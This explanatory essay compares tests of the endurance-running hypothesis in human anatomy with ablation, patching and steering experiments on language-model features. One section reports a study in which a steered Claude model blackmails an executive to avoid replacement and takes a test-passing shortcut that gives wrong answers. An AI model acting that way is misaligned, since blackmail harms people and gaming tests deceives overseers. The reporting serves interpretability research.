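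Lieberman and colleagues think that the muscle mainly stops the trunk from tipping forward. Its activity correlated closely with how fast the trunk tipped (*r*² = 0.96). Both increase with speed, so the correlation could be a coincidence, but the students also ran with their hips and knees bent, which the researchers called a "Groucho" gait. The trunk then tipped more slowly and the muscle was less active, as the explanation predicts.

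Bartlett, Sumner and colleagues (2014), in *Activity and functions of the human gluteal muscles*, tested the explanation more directly by fitting people with devices that made it easier or harder to keep the trunk from tipping. Only the lower part of the muscle responded, and they concluded that the hip muscles contribute little to controlling the trunk in running. They also found that the muscle was more active in running than in walking, about as active in climbing as in running, and much more active in sprinting. They attributed its size to many rapid and powerful movements rather than to endurance running alone.

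Carrier proposed the running explanation in 1984 and later produced some of the evidence against this part of it. In *Muscle activation during maximal effort tasks*, Carrier, Schilling and Anders (2015) recorded activity in 13 back and leg muscles while 17 active men walked, ran at 12 kilometres an hour, ran uphill at 16, sprinted, jumped, punched, pushed and lifted. The researchers assumed that selection makes a muscle just large enough for the most demanding thing its owner needs to do, because extra muscle takes energy to maintain and carry. If so, the activity that works a muscle hardest should be a clue to why it is that size.

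Jumping produced the highest typical activity in eight of the muscles and punching in the other five, including the gluteus maximus. Running at 12 kilometres an hour typically produced 41 per cent as much activity as jumping. Carrier and colleagues concluded that the muscles' size reflects explosive movements more than endurance running, and that fighting may have shaped them.

This test could hardly have favoured endurance running, because nobody can keep up a maximal effort for hours. A distance runner might still need a large muscle so that each part of it works well below its limit and tires slowly. Carrier and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment left out throwing, spear thrusting and carrying, and that the longer legs, shorter toes and lighter upper body of *Homo* seem to suit economical walking and running better than fighting.

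The recordings are good evidence that level walking does not explain the size of the gluteus maximus. They don't single out endurance running as the alternative explanation, and the sprinting result counts against interpreting them that way.

### Whether running costs the same at every speed

Carrier argued that a human hunter could choose the worst pace for the prey because humans, unlike four-legged animals, supposedly had no optimal running speed. Steudel-Numbers and Wall-Scheffler (2009), in *Optimal running speed and the evolution of hominin hunting strategies*, point out that there was little evidence for either claim. One influential study of humans had tested two men, and the evidence for optimal speeds in animals came from three ponies.

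Part of the problem was that most researchers had measured energy per minute, where a best speed is hard to see. Suppose that the energy a runner uses per minute at speed *v* is

*E* = *a* + *bv* + *cv*²

The energy per unit of distance is then

*E*/*v* = *a*/*v* + *b* + *cv*

If *c* is small, the first curve is almost a straight line. The second still falls and then rises, with its lowest point at *v* = √(*a*/*c*). The energy used per kilometre is constant only if both *a* and *c* are zero. The energy the body uses at rest is part of *a*, so studies that subtract it will find a lower best speed.

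Steudel-Numbers and Wall-Scheffler had nine people run at six speeds for five minutes each, in random order, over at least five days. For energy per minute, a straight line had an average *R*² of 0.984 and a curve 0.998. For energy per kilometre, the line averaged 0.41 and the curve 0.94. A curve of this kind can never fit worse than a line, so the comparison slightly overstates the evidence for curvature. But a curve fitted to six points of pure noise would average only about 0.4, so the curvature in energy per kilometre is almost certainly real.

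The most efficient running speed averaged 13.3 kilometres an hour for the men and 10.4 for the women. The men were taller, heavier and longer-legged, and the researchers suspect that size explains the difference. Over 27.8 kilometres, the average length of the hunts on foot in one set of observations, the men would use 1,798 kilocalories at their most efficient speed and 302 more, or 17 per cent, at their least efficient. For the women the difference was 11 per cent. All the men and most of the women were least efficient at their slowest running speed, so a slow, steady run would have been a poor choice of pace for a chase.

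Carrier was therefore wrong that human runners have no best speed. His argument could still hold if running at the wrong speed wastes less energy in humans than in their prey, but testing this requires similar measurements on the prey. Apart from the ponies, studies of four-legged animals had reported no best speed within a gait, but Steudel-Numbers and Wall-Scheffler think that most of these studies were too crude to detect one. They conclude that humans and four-legged animals are probably alike in this respect. Nine runners and three ponies are a small sample, but those who say that humans are different now need to provide evidence for it.

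### One bone, several functions

Experiments on living people can show what a trait does in a modern human body. Applying the result to a fossil also requires assuming that similar bones worked in similar ways. In *Variability and the form–function framework in evolutionary biomechanics and human locomotion*, Murray (2022) argues that this assumption often fails, because the same bone can serve several functions and differently shaped bones can serve the same function.

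Her clearest example of the first is the human ankle. Its skeleton suits walking on the ground, but people who climb trees throughout their lives can bend their ankles almost as far as wild chimpanzees do, a bend that would injure most other people. Practice has changed their soft tissue, so someone who had only the bones could not tell that they climbed.

Different anatomical forms can do the same job. Anything that walks on two legs has to keep its pelvis level while one foot is off the ground, and humans and chimpanzees do this with differently shaped pelvises and different muscle forces. Similarly, according to *Foot shape is related to load-induced shape deformations*, gibbons and some monkeys have completely flat feet but still store elastic energy in the sole, by bending the foot in the opposite direction from an arched foot. A fossil foot without an arch might therefore have stored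 elastic energy in another way.

Murray mentions the endurance running hypothesis among the important ideas that depend on inferring function from form. Her argument weakens any claim that a particular bone shows that an animal ran. It is less of a problem for claims about how *well* an animal could run, because two bodies that can do the same thing may use very different amounts of energy to do it. For example, people can walk on the balls of their feet, but this takes 50% more energy than normal walking.

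### Tested and untested traits

The table includes two foot traits not on Bramble and Lieberman's list, the heel-down posture and the small muscles of the sole, because the experiments on them compared walking with running.

| Result | Trait | Main finding | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger effect on running | Spring in the arch | Blocking it raised the cost of level running by 6% and left walking unchanged | No clear effect uphill; only one slow walking speed |
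| Larger effect on running | Short toes | Longer toes meant more muscle work in running, with no clear effect in walking | Energy use not measured; other studies favour long toes |
| Similar or larger effect on walking | Heel-down posture | Raising the heels added 53% to the cost of walking and nothing clear to running | Few runners at each speed |
| Similar or larger effect on walking | Long legs | Lower cost in both gaits | Shared benefit cannot separate the two |
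| Similar or larger effect on walking | Small foot muscles | Blocking them weakened push-off in both gaits | Other muscles compensated |
| Contested | Large gluteus maximus | More active in running than in walking | Much more active in sprinting; most active in punching |
| Contested | Long Achilles tendon | Shorter heels store more energy in it | Effect on cost disputed; tendon length not tested |
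| Contested | Same cost at every running speed | Early studies found no best speed | Nine runners each had one |
| Untested in these experiments | Nuchal ligament, free-turning shoulders, short forearms, narrow waist, narrow pelvis, large leg joints | | |

The complaint that nobody had measured the traits was largely fair in 2004 and is still fair for most of the list, but it is out of date for the foot. These experiments bear on five of the 26 features. The arch is the only one where researchers changed the feature itself and found that running then took more energy but walking did not. Critics who reject the arch or the toes as running traits now have to address these measurements.

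Even the arch result gives only *p* in Arnold's formula, the effect on performance, and not *q*, the effect of that performance on fitness. A 6 per cent saving would have mattered far more to people who ran down game every week than to people who hardly ever ran. The timing is also uncertain, since Stearne and colleagues cite fossil evidence that *Australopithecus afarensis* already had at least a partial arch about 3.2 million years ago.

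The heel-down foot has by far the largest effect on energy use in the table, but its present benefit may not explain its origin. If Cunningham and colleagues are right, apes were putting their heels down long before any of them walked on two legs. Someone who relied only on the treadmill measurements would call the trait an adaptation for two-legged walking.

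## Interventions on features inside a network

Researchers had to make stiff insoles to stop the arch of a runner's foot from working, and then had to give people two weeks to adjust. In a neural network, a researcher can remove one feature while the model processes one word, then run the same input again with the feature restored and nothing else changed. Sharkey and colleagues write that this kind of access and control is impossible in biological systems. It makes testing claims about a part's effect much easier, but the results can still be misleading.

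### Ablation, patching and steering as procedures

As in the autoencoder's formula, **x** is the network's internal activity, here at one layer and one token, and each feature has a unit-length direction **d** and an activity *f*. Let *B*(**x**) measure what the model does next, such as the probability that it makes a false claim.

Ablation removes the feature's contribution:

effect of ablation = *B*(**x**) − *B*(**x** − *f* **d**)

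A positive result means the model showed more of the behaviour with the feature than without it. Some researchers set *f* to its average value instead of zero, because zero is an unusual state for a feature that is always somewhat active.

In activation patching, the researcher copies the feature's activity on a second input into the run on the first:

effect of patching = *B*(**x**₁ + (*f*₂ − *f*₁) **d**) − *B*(**x**₁)

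A simpler version replaces all of **x**₁ with **x**₂, as in the example where activity from a prompt about Italy moves the answer from Paris towards Rome.

Steering adds a chosen direction **s** with a chosen strength *α*:

effect of steering = *B*(**x** + *α* **s**) − *B*(**x**)

One way to find **s** is to subtract one average from another. To get a direction that would change the rhyme a model was going to use, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, averaged the model's activity over lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracted the average over lines that rhyme with "sick". They multiplied the difference by 1.5 because slightly larger pushes worked more consistently.

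Ablation tests necessity, or whether the model needs the feature for the behaviour. Steering tests sufficiency, or whether adding the feature is enough to produce the behaviour in that context. Patching can test either. Copying the feature from an input that produces the behaviour to one that does not tests sufficiency, and copying it in the opposite direction tests necessity.

To test specificity, a researcher has to compare the feature's effect on the labelled behaviour with its effect on other behaviours, and with the effect of changing something else in the network by the same amount.

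In many papers, researchers suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activity, which is more drastic than ablation. If the activity is 8, ablation lowers it by 8, to zero, while setting it to −8 lowers it by 16. If the behaviour then stops, the model may still not have needed the feature, because pushing the activity below zero could have stopped the behaviour.

### An example with a feature labelled "deception"

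Suppose a feature labelled "deception" has an activity of 8 in a model whose **x** contains 4,096 numbers and has a length of 100. A researcher removes the feature and wants to know whether any other change would have had the same effect.

For comparison, the researcher should push **x** by 8 in a random direction, which changes it as much as removing the feature does. Removing the activity along a random direction would be too weak a comparison, because that activity would typically be only about 100/√4,096, or 1.6, a fifth of the feature's. The results below are invented, with 1,000 answers for each percentage.

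| Behaviour | No change | Feature removed | Random push of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims when selling a faulty car | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| False claims when making up an alibi | 50% | 47% | 48% |
| Superlatives in honest advertisements | 60% | 35% | 59% |
| Errors in arithmetic | 10% | 12% | 11% |

The results so far support the label. Removing the feature cuts false claims about the car by 18 percentage points, while the random push cuts them by 2, so about 16 points depend on this particular direction. The model's arithmetic barely gets worse, so the ablation has not simply damaged the model.

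The other two rows count against it. The feature makes almost no difference to the alibis, although a false alibi is a clear case of deception. It has a large effect on honest advertisements, which lose 24 points more of their superlatives than under the random push. The feature seems to promote sales talk, which includes false claims when the car is faulty.

Steering would not have exposed the mistake if the researcher had tried it only on the car. Adding the feature might raise false claims from 40 to 68 per cent, while adding a random vector of the same size raised them to 41. The feature would then have passed tests of necessity and sufficiency despite having the wrong label.

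A single random direction might be unusual, so it is better to compare the feature's effect with the effects of many random directions. Comparing it with other real features is a stricter test, because a network may hardly respond to a direction it never uses.

*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports tests of a vector that makes Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, use more analogies. Adding the vector raised one score to 3.94, while random vectors of the same size left it at about 3.22. Subtracting the vector on prompts that normally produce analogies lowered an analogy score from 3.22 to 2.41. The model also used more analogies when the researchers added the vector on creative-writing prompts that do not call for them. It remained fluent, so the vector was not just making the text simpler or worse.

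### Planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

One of the best-known claims about features concerns a rhyming couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A language model produces one token at a time, so it could have started the second line without a planned ending and picked a rhyming word only when it reached the end. The researchers call this improvisation, and they expected to find it. The alternative is planning, in which the model selects a possible last word before starting the line and then writes the line to lead to that word.

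The researchers first built a replacement for part of the model, called a cross-layer transcoder. It is related to the sparse autoencoder and imitates what the model's layers compute, using 30 million features that are each inactive on most text. They used it to trace which features influenced which others. On the newline character that ends the first line, they found active features for "rabbit" and "habit", before the model had written any of the second line.

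The replacement model only approximates the original, so the researchers treated this as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the line end in "habit", the next candidate. Suppressing the feature for words that rhyme with "it" made the line end in "jaguar", which does not rhyme.

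The researchers then suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green" from another poem. They made this change at each token in turn, and it affected the last word only when they made it at the newline.

The features also affected the earlier words in the line. With the "rabbit" feature suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", dropping the comparison that had led up to "rabbit". This is the best evidence for planning, because a feature that only supplied the last word would not have changed the rest of the line.

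Finally, they added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70 per cent of them. After a first line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which does not rhyme. In one printed example, adding "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents some of the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

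These experiments test all three properties. Suppression tests necessity, though only for the word "rabbit", since the model could still produce another rhyme. Adding a word tests sufficiency. Comparing tokens tests whether the effect is specific to location, and the contrast between "habit" and "jaguar" shows that the word feature and the rhyme feature have different effects. The researchers chose their labels before they measured the effects, so they could not adjust a label to fit the result.

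The main uncertainty is how far the result extends. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their 30 million features missed some or because the model does not always plan. They gained satisfying insight from their tracing method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample". The comparison between tokens comes from one poem. The final test used only 25 poems, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 50 to 85 per cent.

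### The same test in other models

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot examine the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they have looked for planned rhymes in models whose weights are public. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) first trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from activity at the newline. The probes worked well in the largest models of all three families studied. Ma and Rui then ran the models on pairs of poems with different rhymes and copied the activity at the newline from one poem into the other.

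In Gemma 3 27B, this intervention moved the second line to the other poem's rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples. It had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, which relied on the last word of the first line throughout, even though a probe could decode the coming rhyme at the newline. The results illustrate Harding's distinction between carrying information and using it. A researcher with only the probes would have reported planning at the newline in all three models.

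Maar and colleagues steered 23 open models and drew a stronger conclusion, calling implicit planning "a universal mechanism". Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. This is weaker evidence of planning than it seems, because changing how a model represents that word is much like giving it a different first line. A model that chose each word without planning ahead would also attend to the altered word and rhyme with it.

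Their better evidence concerns the words in the middle of the line. They took the second lines written by the steered models, deleted the first line and the last word, and asked the model to supply the missing word. It chose a word from the intended rhyme family about as often as it did for lines written without steering. The coming rhyme had therefore shaped the words before it, wherever the model kept that information. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The result for the larger model agrees with Ma and Rui.

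In much smaller models, features at the newline don't seem to affect the rhyme. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four open models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion weights. When Jacopin added a rhyme word's feature at the newline and let the model write the whole line, the word appeared at the start of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme six words later stayed the same.

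He may have picked the wrong features, because he searched for ones that promote a particular word, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced backwards from a rhyme the model had produced. But he also ran a test that didn't depend on choosing features, in which he copied the newline's entire activity, at every layer, from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he didn't intervene. He treats this as a limit on the original finding, not a refutation.

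Jacopin's interventions did work at the last token before the rhyme word. Random features also had their largest effect there, as expected so close to the output, so the location is weak evidence about rhyming. The size of the effect was more informative. In a small Gemma model, the real feature raised its word's probability to 0.48, while the best random feature reached 0.0000036. The original result is harder to explain by closeness to the output, because the newline is many tokens away from the rhyme.

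His results also show why researchers should report an effect's absolute size. In one model, the intervention made a word 157 times more probable, but its probability rose only to about 4.5 in a million, too low for the effect to show up in the text. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), an earlier paper, had presented the effect at the last token as a replication of Anthropic's planning result. Jacopin corrected this in July 2026, after finding that the newline was inactive in these models.

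Planning is easier to find over shorter distances. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count this as planning only if an internal representation of "accountant" causes the model to write both "an" and "accountant". They set features representing the noun to zero in Qwen3 models that had answered correctly, and multiplied them by five in models that had failed.

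Removing the features made the models worse at choosing "an", and boosting them made the models much better. Neither change had much effect on the choice of "a", presumably because "a" is more common and depends less on such features. Hanna and Ameisen also tried randomly chosen active features. Removing these occasionally did harm, but boosting them never improved the choice of article. The improvement from boosting the original features is therefore more persuasive than the harm from removing them, since many more kinds of interference can make a model worse than can make it better. On couplets, though, even the large Qwen3 models seldom planned far ahead.

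Together, the interventions are strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 27B prepare some rhymes at the newline. They also show that models can rhyme well without preparing the rhyme there, much as humans and chimpanzees keep their hips level in different ways.

### Emotion vectors and blackmail

In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic made a more direct claim about function. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they say that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has "functional emotions", meaning that its internal representations of an emotion concept lead it to behave somewhat as a person with that emotion would. They take no position on whether the model feels anything.

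The researchers had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions, which gave one direction, or vector, per emotion. They also removed the main patterns of activity found in neutral text to reduce the influence of things unrelated to emotion.

One test measured the model's preferences by having it choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64. The researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, enough for the model to choose it about 77 per cent of the time over an activity that previously had the same score. The "hostile" vector lowered scores by 303 points.

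The researchers had already measured how each emotion's activity correlated with the model's preferences. Across 35 vectors, those correlations closely predicted the effects of steering (*r* = 0.85). This is a much better test than one or two striking examples, because the prediction could have failed on each vector.

Other experiments tested misbehaviour. In one scenario, the model acts as a company's email assistant, learns that it is about to be replaced, and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, it has to write code that adds up a list faster than is realistically possible, but it can pass the tests with a shortcut that gives wrong answers on other lists. The table shows how often the model used blackmail or the shortcut when researchers shifted the model's activity by 5 per cent of its usual size.

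| Push | Blackmail | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

These results are good evidence that pushing the model towards "desperate" is sufficient to make misbehaviour much more common in a situation that offers something to gain. In the coding task, this happened without any visible sign of desperation in the model's writing.

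The evidence of necessity is less direct. Pushing away from "desperate" eliminated both behaviours, but subtracting a fixed amount of a vector can do more than remove what was already present, just as setting a feature to a negative value can. The four rows of the table are also not independent tests, because the "calm" vector makes the word "desperate" less likely, so pushing towards one probably pushes away from the other.

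Steering with either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail less common, so neither steering in general nor negative mood alone can explain the effect of the "desperate" vector. The "desperate" vector also made the model harsher towards users in a separate test. An emotion should have such wide effects, but they would also fit a label such as "urgency" or "pressure to finish", and the vector does promote the word "urgent". Testing it in a scenario that is urgent but hopeful would help to separate these labels.

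A single measure of behaviour can also hide part of the effect. The "angry" vector made blackmail more common at low strength but less common at high strength, because the model instead exposed the affair to the whole company, which left it with nothing to threaten. The blackmail results also come from an earlier version of the model, because the released version recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone.

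Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the representations are "not merely an incidental by-product of language modeling". This is right in the sense of causal-role function, since changing the vectors changes what the model does. But they also think the model largely acquired these representations while learning to predict human writing, before it was trained as an assistant. The representations' effect on blackmail could therefore still be a by-product in the evolutionary sense.

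### Selective units and important units

Interventions would be less necessary if the parts of a network with the clearest responses were also the most important. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) tested whether the most class-selective units in image-recognition networks also mattered most to the network's output. A unit is class-selective if it responds much more to one kind of picture, such as dogs, than to others.

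In early layers, selective units tended to matter less than others, and in later layers the researchers found no relationship between selectivity and importance. Units that nobody could label were about as important as units with an obvious label.

Later findings were mixed. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites one study that replicated the result and another in which removing units that respond to lines at a particular angle did more damage than removing less selective units. The effect of removing a unit may therefore depend on what it is selective for. The paper also suggests that the findings could conflict because all of these studies removed units one at a time.

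It raises a more basic objection too. Removing a unit shows whether the finished network uses it, but not whether the network had to develop a unit of that kind. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with an extra term in the loss:

*L*′ = *L* + *λS*

Here *L* is the ordinary loss, *S* is the average selectivity of the units, and *λ* sets how strongly training discourages selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that class selectivity was not necessary for the networks, and that in some cases learning it made them perform worse. Networks with less selectivity also performed better on naturally degraded images.

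A selective unit can be called necessary because the trained network depends on it, or because the network could not have learned the task without such a unit. The first can be true without the second. Similarly, an anatomist who blocks the arch of a runner's foot can show that this runner depends on it, but cannot show that a flat-footed lineage would have run badly.

### Backup parts and absorbed pushes

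Removing a single part can also fail to show that the network uses it, because other parts may compensate, as the hips did for the blocked foot muscles. A network's weights stay fixed during an ablation, so it cannot learn to compensate, but it may already contain another part that does the same job.

Ma and Rui tested which attention heads in Gemma 3 27B carried the rhyme to the newline. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, so someone who tested the heads one by one would have concluded that none of them mattered. Patching the three most likely heads together had almost no effect. Patching five together changed the rhyme in 46 per cent of samples, nearly three-quarters of the effect of replacing all the activity at the newline.

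This is hard to avoid because a model with 1,000 heads has about 8 trillion possible groups of five, too many to try. Ma and Rui narrowed the search by ranking heads by how strongly they attended from the newline to the rhyme word. This worked well, but this kind of ranking would miss a backup that becomes important only after another head fails.

Later layers can also cancel a change. In the earlier of his two papers, Jacopin added the difference between a model's activity for France and for Germany, which could change its answer from Paris to Berlin. When the added change was less than about 1.2 times the natural difference, it disappeared within one or two layers. He reports absorption of 81 per cent in a small Llama model and 92 per cent in a small Gemma model. For rhyme features, however, even small changes had proportional effects.

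A researcher who tried only one weak push on the France prompt would therefore have found no effect, although a slightly stronger push changes the answer. Trying a range of strengths avoids this problem. Combining interventions can also help. In one poem, adding a new rhyme word while suppressing the old ones changed a key head's attention about 13 times as much as adding the new word alone.

### Unfamiliar states and unused pathways

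Stronger pushes can mislead researchers. In the France example, even the smallest push that worked was larger than the difference between two ordinary prompts. Naomi Saphra argues in *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, that interventions can put a model in situations it was never trained to handle. The model may then behave erratically, and researchers may mistake this behaviour for part of its normal strategy.

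*Does GPT-2 have a fear direction* tries to repeat Anthropic's emotion experiments on GPT-2, a much older model. At an intervention strength of 10, the model wrote "I was so confused" over and over, and at 15 it switched to "I was so angry". Anger also had different effects at different strengths in Claude, but the paper does not count this resemblance as support, because GPT-2 falls into loops whenever something disturbs it, and the phrase it repeats may be an accident.

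Even the better experiments sometimes raise features far above their normal activity. To make Claude 3.5 Haiku give a synonym when the prompt asked for an antonym, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features to six times their normal activity. The model then produced sensible synonyms, in the right language for prompts in several languages, which is unlikely to be chance. Even when both are unusually strong, an intervention with a precise and predictable result is much more convincing than one that only disrupts the model.

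Patching avoids some of this difficulty because it takes values that occurred on one real input and copies them into the model's run on another. But a value that is normal in one context can be abnormal in another, and patching along a single direction can even activate a pathway that the model used on neither input.

Suppose that a direction **u** has an activity of −1 when a prompt is about France and 1 when it is about Italy, but later layers ignore it. Another direction **w**, at right angles to **u**, makes the model answer "Rome" when it is active, but it is at zero on both prompts. A researcher tests the direction midway between them:

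**d** = (**u** + **w**)/√2

On the France prompt, the activity along **d** is −1/√2, and on the Italy prompt it is 1/√2. The difference is √2, so the patch gives

−**u** + √2 **d** = −**u** + **u** + **w** = **w**

The model now answers "Rome" because the patch switched on **w**, which neither prompt had done. The researcher concludes that **d** carries the name of the country, but the experiment shows only that the patch can control the model's answer, not how the model normally chooses a capital.

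Patching the two directions separately would reveal the problem, because only patching their mixture has an effect. Changing **u** from −1 to 1 has no effect because later layers ignore it, and patching **w** has no effect because its activity is the same on both prompts.

A direction should not be rejected just because later layers ignore part of it. They probably ignore many directions, and a direction that the network uses may overlap with some of them. The direction should be judged by whether the part that later layers respond to also differs between ordinary inputs. If it does, the patch is changing something that the model could have been using all along.

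### Whether networks are easier to study than bodies

Present effects are much easier to study in networks than in runners. Jacopin collected 8,640 lines of verse under various interventions using a single consumer graphics card. He was also able to repeat his interventions with random features, whereas fitting runners with random insoles would be expensive and physically hard on them.

Interventions on networks have the greatest advantage over experiments on bodies when testing specificity. The experiments on feet compared running only with walking, but a researcher can test a "deception" feature on alibis, advertisements, arithmetic and many other tasks, and so has little reason to test only the behaviour named in the label.

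Only Anthropic can change the features of Claude 3.5 Haiku or Sonnet 4.5, so other researchers have to test its claims on different models. This makes a failed replication hard to interpret. When Jacopin found no planning at the newline, the reason could have been the size of the model, the features he used or a flaw in the original result.

Being able to change any part of a network also doesn't show researchers which parts to change. A network's activity can be divided into directions in infinitely many ways, and Williams and colleagues argue that no single division is correct for every purpose. They recommend judging a division by how well it helps researchers understand, predict and control the network. Interventions provide evidence of this, but only for the directions researchers think to try. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs*, written by a neurobiology group, similarly argues that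 all the pieces of a language model are visible, so the remaining task is to explain what they do together in terms people can understand.

Experimental results generalize more easily across people than across networks. People share much the same anatomy, so the results of a careful experiment on the arches of 17 men probably apply to most other people. Networks of similar size and ability can differ in basic ways. For example, copying the newline's activity changed the rhyme in Gemma 3 27B but had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B, although both models write rhyming couplets. Researchers who establish a function in one network therefore have to test it again in the next.

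## Control tests: rival explanations, untrained networks and random baselines

A researcher who repeats a test in a second network also needs to know whether the test can give a negative result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the fish's brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis covered many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If one test in twenty gives a false alarm, 10,000 tests will give about 500 false alarms.

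Interpretability researchers can run a control by analysing a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Anthropologists know of no early humans who never ran, so their main control is to compare the running explanation with others that could account for the same body.

### Rivals to the running explanation

| Explanation | What it predicts that the running explanation does not | Traits it might explain |
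|---|---|---|
| Walking | The trait helps walkers at least as much as runners | Long legs, large leg joints |
| Throwing | Restricting the trait slows a throw more than it hinders a run | Free-turning shoulders, tall waist |
| Less climbing | The trait changes once hominins leave the trees, whether or not they run | Low shoulders, short forearms |
| Fighting | Muscles suit brief, maximal efforts, and the arms stay powerful | Large gluteus maximus |
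| Larger bodies | The trait is the size expected in any primate of that mass | Large joints, long legs |
| Neutral change | The trait affects no performance, and the change is small enough to be chance | Minor changes in proportions |

The laboratory experiments on feet have compared walking with running, but nobody has run comparable tests of the other rival explanations. Bramble and Lieberman raised throwing as a possible reason for shoulders that turn independently of the head. A tall waist should also help a thrower twist the trunk. Researchers could fit people with braces that limit this twisting, then measure how fast they throw and how much energy they use to run. If the braces halved throwing speed but hardly changed the energy used to run, throwing would be the better explanation for these traits, though it still wouldn't explain the springs in the legs.

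The climbing explanation doesn't require a new benefit. If early *Homo* seldom climbed, selection would have stopped maintaining a climber's arms and shoulders, which could then have changed for minor reasons. Monkeys that live mostly on the ground offer a partial test, because no primate except humans runs long distances. If these monkeys share a trait with us, the trait can evolve without endurance running. The comparison is weaker for shoulders, since monkeys also use their arms for walking.

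Fighting could explain a powerful buttock muscle, but it doesn't explain light forearms well. Relative to body mass, the human forearm is about half as heavy as a chimpanzee's. Bramble and Lieberman point out that a lighter forearm takes less effort to hold bent during a run. It presumably also makes for a weaker punch. Finding larger effects in men would do little to distinguish the two explanations, since both predict this if men did most of the fighting and most of the hunting.

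Body size is a more serious rival explanation because it can change many traits at once. If an animal doubles in mass and keeps the same shape, the area of its joints grows by a factor of 2^(2/3), or 1.59, while the load on them doubles. Each square centimetre then carries 26 per cent more. Large animals therefore need proportionally larger joints even if they never run. The right test is to plot joint size against body mass across many primates and see whether *Homo* lies above the fitted line. Bramble and Lieberman report that most joints in the lower body of *Homo* are larger for its mass than those of chimpanzees or *Australopithecus*, and that the arm joints did not grow to match. This counts against a general effect of size, but walking on two legs would also enlarge only the lower-body joints.

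Murray describes a related problem with inferring activity from the strength of limb bones. Body mass loads the leg bones regardless of activity, so researchers estimate mass from the skeleton and remove its effect. The remaining differences in strength still reflect a mixture of muscle and ground forces, and nobody can measure either in a fossil. Murray also notes that childbirth and the need to shed heat affect the shape of the pelvis, which adds two more rival explanations for the narrow pelvis on the list of running traits.

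Neutral change makes a prediction about amounts. A standard result in population genetics gives the typical distance that the average of a trait drifts in *t* generations:

drift ≈ √(*h*²*t*/*N*)

The distance is in standard deviations of the trait within the population, *h*² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit, and *N* is the effective population size. With *h*² = 0.5, *N* = 10,000 and 40,000 generations, which is about a million years, the distance is √2, or 1.4 standard deviations. Drift alone could therefore explain a change of one standard deviation. Bramble and Lieberman put the increase in relative leg length between *Australopithecus afarensis* and *Homo erectus* at possibly up to 50 per cent, while one standard deviation of leg length in living people is only about 5 per cent. Even half of that increase would be hard to attribute to drift, although it could still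 have come from walking or from a larger body.

A supporter of the running hypothesis can reply that running explains most of the body at once, whereas each rival explanation covers only part of it. This would be a strong argument if the list of traits were a fair sample of human anatomy.

### Choosing the traits in advance

Suppose that the human skeleton differs from a chimpanzee's in 200 ways, and that an ingenious anatomist could think of a use in running for 13 per cent of them even if running had played no part in our evolution. The anatomist would then have a list of 26 traits that all seemed to fit. If the anatomist had instead chosen 30 separate traits before thinking about running, the chance of finding a use for 26 or more of them would be less than one in a billion billion. Readers who saw only the 26 matches could not tell how the anatomist had chosen the traits. Bramble and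 Lieberman gave no rule for choosing their 26 traits and did not report the ones they passed over.

Supporters of other hypotheses have also compiled long lists of traits that seem to fit. According to the aquatic ape hypothesis, which most anthropologists reject, human ancestors spent a period living partly in water. Its supporters' list includes bare skin, which Carrier explained by running.

A fairer procedure would have five steps:

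1. Choose the traits by a rule that doesn't mention running, such as every measurement in a standard set on which humans and chimpanzees differ by a stated amount. Treat measurements that rise and fall together as one trait.
2. Ask specialists in biomechanics how each trait would affect several activities, without telling them which activity is under test. Include swimming as a decoy.
3. Publish the predictions, along with the number of failures that would count against the running hypothesis.
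4. Have other people measure the skeletons and fossils without knowing the predictions.
5. Compare the score for running with the scores for its rivals and for the decoy.

Psychologists adopted the third step, which they call pre-registration, after a wave of false positives in their field. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends it to interpretability researchers.

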